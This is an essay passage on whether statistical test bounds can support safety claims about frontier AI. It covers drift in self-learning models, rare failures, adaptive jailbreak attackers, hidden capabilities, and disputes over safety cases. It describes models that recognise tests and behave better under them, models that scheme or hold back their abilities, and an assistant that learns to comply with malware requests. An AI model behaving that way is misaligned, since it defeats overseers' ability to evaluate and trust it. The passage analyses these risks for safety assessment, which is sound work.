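
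Frontier rules are stricter than change plans in other ways. A change plan has no expiry date, whereas the European code requires regular updates for the most capable models. Under the code, an incident with another company's similar model can force a developer to reconsider its own. The code also normally involves outside evaluators, while FDA leaves the maker to test a planned update.

A change plan for a whole new generation of models would make little sense, because nobody can list their abilities in advance. Plans for smaller changes are more promising. The developer in the water case could agree with the AI Office that it may double the model's reasoning budget if the model still solves fewer than an agreed share of a secret set of hacking exercises. They could agree on the same condition for fine-tuning that uses less than a set amount of computation. Adding a new tool would fall outside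 the plan, as a new type of patient data usually does for a stroke alert.

### Models that learn from their users

All these rules assume that a developer finishes a version, tests it and then releases it. A model that changes its own weights while people use it would have no finished version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) distinguishes such a model from a chatbot that remembers a user's name or looks up a document without changing its weights. A developer can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful lesson from the weights. As of January 2026, according to the paper, frontier models were still some way from learning like this at scale.

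Its example is a coding assistant that learns from which suggestions users accept. Before release, the assistant refuses to write malware. Some users then object, many of them truthfully, that they are security professionals. The assistant learns that giving way after an objection usually pleases people, so over thousands of conversations it refuses less often, even though no one has attacked it and no engineer has decided to change it. It may also pick up knowledge of security flaws from legitimate researchers, or learn to be more careful when a conversation resembles a test.

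One proposed remedy is a drift bound, which triggers a new evaluation when the model has changed too much from the version that evaluators tested. Comparing the model only with the previous day's version could miss a gradual decline. Suppose the assistant refuses 99% of requests for malware at release, and that rate falls by 0.1 percentage points a day. Each day's change would be hard to notice, but the total decline from the tested version would reach a 2-point limit after 20 days. Without a limit, the assistant would refuse only about 81% of such requests after six months.

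A drift bound covers only what the developer measures, so a bound on refusals won't show whether the model has learned about security flaws. If tests are frequent, the model can also learn from them and get better at passing, which the developer can avoid by testing a frozen copy. The Oxford group also wants to monitor the model's internals to check that the mechanisms behind its refusals remain after each round of learning, but the methods for tracking those mechanisms as the model keeps changing aren't mature.

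The developer could also collect what the model learns, apply it to a copy once a week, and release the copy only if it passes the tests. Users would get the improvements a few days later, and evaluators would again have a fixed version to test each week. This doesn't work as well if every customer's copy learns separately, because 10,000 customers would mean 10,000 models to test each week. The developer would then have to keep the learning in a separate component that can't alter the model's refusals, and the safety case would need evidence that the separation holds. Researchers have proposed such designs, but they are not yet fully developed.

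## Whether bounds can support claims about rare or deliberate failures

A stroke alert that misses one blockage in twenty fails often enough for a group of hospitals to measure its miss rate. The failures that worry regulators of frontier AI are far rarer, and some happen only because a person, or the model itself, tries to cause them. These failures are the hardest test of the last premise in the case for accepting bounds, which is that testers can sample the harms that matter.

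### Three million conversations per version

Suppose a developer wants to show that its chatbot gives dangerous help in fewer than one in a million conversations. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence requires about three million test conversations without a failure, and those conversations must be independent and representative of actual use. A test that allowed one failure would need about 4.7 million conversations.

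Even a good chatbot could easily fail the test. If its true failure rate is one in two million, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of getting through three million conversations without a failure.

Grading three million conversations at a minute each would take people 50,000 hours. An AI grader could do most of the grading if people checked whatever it flagged, but if it caught only 60% of failures, the developer would need five million conversations instead of three million. If evidence about one version doesn't apply to the next, a developer that updates every month needs at least 36 million conversations a year.

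The resulting claim would still be modest. Deployed language models process billions of queries a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). A failure rate of one in a million means 1,000 failures for every billion queries.

### How aviation ran into the same limit

Aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour posed the same problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test software against a similar target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight. A single copy that just met the target would run for about 1.1 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would come after about 114 years on average, and they note that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

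They also examined two shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate. In one program, the rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is redundancy, in which three teams write separate versions of a program and the computer uses the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two or more fail together in only about three runs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. So someone has to measure the rate of shared failures directly, which again takes an infeasible amount of testing.

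AI developers are similarly tempted to multiply failure rates when they combine safeguards. Suppose a model complies with 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests, and a separate filter misses 1 in 1,000. The combined failure rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000, because a request disguised as an exam question may fool both. Multiplying the rates to get one in a million assumes that the two safeguards fail independently. To show that the combined rate is below one in a million, the developer would need to test them together on three million dangerous requests.

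Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean record allows anyone to predict. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees no failure during a period t₀, the chance of no failure during a further period t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The observer can therefore give only even odds that the next period of equal length will also be clean. After three million clean conversations, the chance that the next billion are also clean is about 0.3%.

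Anyone who is very confident in a system after a modest test must have been confident in it before the test. In one example, engineers want to conclude that a system has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing, but they can test it for only a thousand hours. To reach that conclusion, they must believe before testing that the chance is already 46%.

Littlewood and Strigini also doubted that a long series of small improvements avoids the problem. A fix can introduce a new fault, and they saw no way to rule that out except to run the software for a long time again. In some large systems, further fixes eventually became as likely to reduce reliability as to increase it.

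Testing has become much cheaper since then. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accepted that faster computers allow very long simulated tests, but argued that the main doubts are then about the simulation and the program that judges the results. They also said they had never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. The same doubts seem to apply to chatbots. A large developer could afford three million test conversations, but it would have trouble showing that they resemble real ones and that its grader catches the failures.

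### Starting from what engineers already know

People who test an aircraft or a car already have some reason to think it safe. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) takes such reasons into account using a method called conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a probability for every possible failure rate, whereas this method requires only one or two beliefs that the assessor can defend. It then uses the least favourable set of probabilities consistent with those beliefs.

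One example is a self-driving car that has to be at least as safe as human drivers, who have about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. A standard calculation requires 275 million miles without a death for 95% confidence that the car is that safe. If the assessor is 90% sure beforehand that the car is a hundred times safer than people, 69 million miles are enough. If the assessor is only 10% sure, the figure rises to 476 million. For the chatbot, the same formula gives about 750,000 conversations if the assessor is 90% sure and 5.2 million if the assessor is 10% sure.

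They then consider a new version of the car. The old one has driven its 69 million miles, and the assessor has some confidence that the new version is no worse. The last column applies their formula to the chatbot, whose old version has passed 750,000 conversations:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death | Further conversations without a failure |
|---|---|---|
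| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million | 200,000 |
| 80% | 170 million | 1.9 million |

If the assessor is 80% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version needs more testing than the old one did. This is because the assessor's strong initial belief was about the old version, and all they know about the new one is that it is probably no worse. A very long record without failures can even make the new version harder to justify, because it suggests that the old version was exceptionally safe, which leaves more room for the new one to be worse.

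The savings therefore depend on the source of the 99% figure. Comparing two chatbot versions on 1,000 questions can't justify it. Even if they agreed on all 1,000, they might disagree on up to 0.3% of questions overall, which is 3,000 times the failure rate at issue.

Being certain that an update is an improvement doesn't justify reusing the old evidence unchanged either. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako et al., 2020) shows that an assessor who applies beliefs about the old software to its better replacement will be too optimistic after testing. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that the old version never fails, and think that otherwise it fails once in 100 uses. The update might only reduce this fault to one failure in 10,000 uses. A thousand tests would almost certainly expose the large fault but would probably miss the small one. If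 the tests are clean, the old beliefs give an expected failure rate of about 1 in 20 million, but the correct figure is about 1 in 110,000.

A developer might base its initial confidence on its track record. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives a formula for this too. After n successes in n attempts, an observer who began with no opinion should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten safe models would justify 92% confidence that the eleventh is safe, if it resembles the others. But new generations of frontier models often differ from earlier ones, and nobody can be sure that the earlier ones were safe in the relevant sense.

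Evidence also loses much of its value when conditions change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving. If we are 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

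Another reply is to ask for less confidence at first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that a new type of aircraft needs enough evidence for only its first six months, when few are flying. The record from those months then supports flying a larger fleet for the next six. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar staged deployment of self-driving cars. The approach still needs strong initial evidence. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no initial evidence would put the chance of a failure at 50% each time total use doubled. Monthly updates also keep interrupting the record, and waiting for the first failure is unacceptable if it could kill thousands of people.

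### Forecasting failures that haven't happened yet

A model that refuses a question once may answer it on the hundredth attempt. Jones and colleagues therefore try to get more information from each test question by estimating its elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Even when a test produces no failures, these estimates can show which questions came close to producing one.

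The highest of these probabilities grows in a fairly regular way with the number of questions. If Q(n) is the level that only one question in n reaches, then approximately

−ln Q(n) = c × n⁻ᵏ

Jones and colleagues estimate c and k from the ten most dangerous questions in a small test, then extrapolate to larger sets of questions. Suppose one question in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.001%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. The left side then falls from 11.5 to 6.9, a factor of 0.6. If it keeps falling by that factor for every tenfold increase in the number of questions, the worst question in 10,000 should have an elicitation probability of about 1.6%, and the worst in 100,000 about 8%.

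In the main experiment, an AI model wrote 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these questions to forecast the highest probability that any one of 10,000 to 90,000 other questions would produce a particular harmful sentence. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and they report 86% for forecasts from 900 questions to 90,000. Their method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a bell curve.

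The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three powers of ten on average. Because the probability of one exact sentence can be tiny, errors this large as ratios can still be small in absolute terms, and the average error was always less than 2 percentage points. In a more realistic test with full answers, the forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst question would succeed on more than half of attempts.

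The researchers also tested the method on misaligned choices, such as a model preferring an option that gives it more power. They varied the instructions that set up the model for a particular job and forecast how often such instructions would lead it to choose the misaligned option in multiple-choice scenarios. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average.

This is a good way to find out that a release is riskier than it looks, and a developer could repeat it for every version. But it doesn't produce a statistical guarantee. The forecasts come without error bars, and about a third of those in the main experiment were too low. Jones and colleagues also assume that users' questions come from the same source as the test questions, and they never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. Going from 1,000 test questions to a billion real ones means extrapolating by a factor of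 a million. They expect the pattern to continue, but as Butler and Finelli warned, a model of failures that is accurate at moderate rates may be wrong at very low ones, and no feasible experiment can show whether it is.

### Error bars on safety tests

Developers can at least report how uncertain their test results are. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of the risks AI agents create while carrying out tasks, derives its test cases from 76 source tasks. Because cases from the same task are related, it calculates its 95% intervals from 5,000 random samples of 76 tasks, allowing repeats within a sample and including every case from each chosen task.

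This method works for common failures but not for rare ones. If an agent never fails in testing, none of the 5,000 draws contains a failure, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. A binomial bound avoids this problem. If all the cases from a task always pass or fail together, 76 tasks without a failure give an upper bound of 3.9%, however many cases each task contains.

Testers can also allow for not knowing how closely their test cases are related. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to assessors who doubt that their tests are independent, but neither this nor the other corrections help if the tests are of the wrong kind.

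### Attackers who search for the worst input

People who want to misuse a model break the assumption that future cases resemble the test cases, because they try one prompt, see how the model responds and adjust the next.

Even unskilled attackers can succeed if enough of them try. If one prompt in a million gets past the safeguards and 10,000 people each try 100 random prompts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. That person can post the prompt online, and everyone else can use it until the developer blocks it. Attacks can then succeed more often than one time in a million, even though the share of random prompts that work hasn't changed.

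Jones and colleagues exclude attackers who adapt. They mention searching directly for bad prompts as an alternative, but this may turn up a prompt so strange that no user would type it, or miss an easy one because the search covered the wrong kinds of prompts.

The developer could instead treat each attacker as one trial. Suppose it hires 60 skilled testers for a week each, and none gets past the safeguards. If they are a random sample of such people, the upper bound on the share who would succeed is about 5%. That is useful, but if 1,000 similar people attacked the model, up to 50 could succeed. To get the bound below 1 in 1,000, the developer would have to hire 3,000 testers. Real attackers may also have more time, or methods invented after the test.

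### Abilities that a test fails to bring out

Suppose a model attempts 1,000 hacking exercises and completes none. The upper bound on its success rate is 0.3%, but this applies only to the prompts, tools and time limit that the testers used. If someone later finds a better prompt or lets the model run code, it might complete 20%. The bound would still be correct for the original test, but a regulator wants to know what the model can do with the best available help.

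Running more exercises doesn't close this gap, because it isn't sampling error. Testers can narrow it by trying harder, for instance by training a copy of the model to do the task, but they can't know how much ability remains hidden.

A bound can support the claim that a model is dangerous much more easily than the claim that it isn't. If the model completes 30 of 100 exercises, the testers can be 95% confident that it would complete at least about 22% of similar ones. Better prompts could only raise its best performance.

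### Models that recognize a test

A bound also assumes that the system behaves in use as it did in the test. This is easy to accept for a stroke alert, because the program can't detect why it was given a scan. But a frontier model may detect that a scenario is artificial and behave better than it otherwise would. System cards, the reports developers publish with their models, describe signs that frontier models recognize some tests, and some newer models show more of these signs than their predecessors.

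The effect on a bound depends on how often the model recognizes that it is being tested. Suppose it recognizes 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those. Of three million tests with no misbehavior, only 300,000 could have detected any, so the bound rises from one in a million to one in 100,000. If the model recognizes every test, the tests provide no bound.

A developer could correct for this if it knew what share of the tests the model recognized. It can look for remarks about testing in the model's written reasoning, but a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation organization, in which additional training reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. This drop is encouraging, but without separate evidence on recognition, a regulator can't tell how much of it comes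 from better behaviour and how much from better detection of tests.

Realistic tests help, especially ones built from records of actual use, but they can't include situations that haven't arisen yet. A model that would misbehave only if it got access to its own weights could pass any number of tests in which it didn't have that access.

### The dispute over numbers in safety cases

Safety cases are supposed to deal with doubts like these by combining tests with other evidence. Safety researchers disagree about whether the conclusion of a safety case should be a number.

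In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini argue that it should. Nobody ever knows for certain that a system meets its target, so an honest assessment has to include doubts about the assumptions as well as the test results, and probability is the natural way to express both. In 1993 they had described a simple, cautious way to do this, which is to assume that the system fails whenever an assumption is false:

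P(failure) ≤ P(assumption is false) + P(failure if the assumption is true)

The same reasoning applies to a claim about a failure rate. Suppose a developer has 95% confidence in a bound if its tests are representative, and is 90% sure that they are. Treating the 95% as a probability, the developer can be at least 85% confident in the bound overall. Running more tests cannot raise this figure above 90%.

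For catastrophic risks, the required level of confidence quickly becomes impossible to support. In their sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues rely on an inability argument to show that the risk of catastrophe is below 10⁻⁷ a year. If a model with the dangerous ability had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the developer would have to be 99.999% sure that its model lacked the ability. No trial with a few hundred volunteers can justify that much confidence.

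Littlewood and Strigini report that some safety engineers they respect reject probabilities for design faults as infeasible and an invitation to self-delusion. Others argue that because testing is infeasible, aviation should keep its established practice of certifying software based on good engineering methods, without a numerical estimate of its failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini reply that any argument about which methods are good enough is an argument about how often systems that pass will fail. They also complain that the profession has collected little evidence on this.

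Feakins and colleagues at the University of York criticize frontier safety cases for a different reason. They say developers mostly argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong with it. They compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of careful decisions throughout their design, not because they passed tests. A proper safety case would start before training and continue until the developer retires the model. It would record each hazard, what the developer did to remove or reduce it, and who accepted the remaining risk.

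They also criticize how the arguments are built. One published example cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but doesn't explain how the evidence supports that claim. They also criticize a proposal to write a separate safety case for each stage, such as pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another.

A related proposal is the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, which Habli and other researchers at York developed for AI systems in general, including those built on frontier models. It addresses the whole system in the setting where people use it, instead of the model alone. A bound on a model's refusals would therefore be a small part of the case, which would also have to cover the product around the model and the people who rely on it.

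The criticism of tests at the end of development is persuasive, since many of the problems above arise when the argument rests entirely on a test. But a longer record doesn't tell a regulator whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Feakins and colleagues illustrate their approach with a case about deceptive models and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The case arranges existing research under controls for development, deployment and the period after release, but sets no level of risk for the controls to achieve. They accept qualitative arguments and expect many of the quantitative methods from older industries to work poorly for frontier AI. But they suggest borrowing safety integrity levels, which set a required amount of risk reduction according to how serious a hazard is. Littlewood and Strigini note that engineers who use one of the main standards for such levels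 still disagree about what compliance proves about a system's reliability.

The two positions are more compatible than they appear. Conservative Bayesian inference requires a defensible belief about safety before testing starts, and the design records that Feakins and colleagues want are the natural source for that belief. But frontier AI lacks a history showing how often models with good design records turn out to be safe. Until someone collects that history, an exact probability of catastrophe would mostly reflect the assessor's opinion.

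### Which frontier claims a bound can support

A bound is still useful for narrower claims. It can support the first three claims below, as long as they keep to the stated cases, but it can't support the other four alone:

| Claim | What a bound can contribute | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model complies with fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests from a defined stream | 3,000 random requests from the stream, with no compliance | Requests from elsewhere |
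| A filter misses fewer than 2% of attacks of a listed type | About 150 random attacks of that type, with none missed | New types of attack |
| An update is no worse on a fixed test suite | A paired comparison with a set margin | Questions outside the suite |
| Nobody can get past the safeguards | A limit on the share of comparable testers who succeed | Better attackers and shared methods |
| The model can't carry out a cyberattack | A limit on its success with the tested prompts and tools | Better prompts and tools, or a model that held back |
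| The model won't sabotage its developer's work | A limit on sabotage in tests it doesn't recognize | Situations that the tests didn't include |
| The risk of catastrophe is below 10⁻⁷ a year | Support for individual steps in the argument | Whether the steps are complete and the assumptions true |

Even the first three take some care. To measure a filter's miss rate in real traffic, the developer has to find dangerous requests that the filter let through. If 1 conversation in 10,000 is dangerous and the filter misses a tenth of those, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 unflagged conversations to find one miss, on average. Developers will therefore often write the attacks themselves, and the bound then covers only the kinds of attack they thought of.

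A fixed suite has the opposite problem. The developer can run each question many times and measure the difference between two versions very precisely, but the result applies only to those questions. This is a good way to catch an update that accidentally weakens refusals.

Whether a statistical bound can support a claim can depend on how the claim is worded. No sample can show that "attackers cannot get past our safeguards", but a test with 60 testers can support the claim that "fewer than 5% of testers with these qualifications get past them in a week". A regulator can then ask how many people with those qualifications might want to attack the model, and what they could do in a second week.
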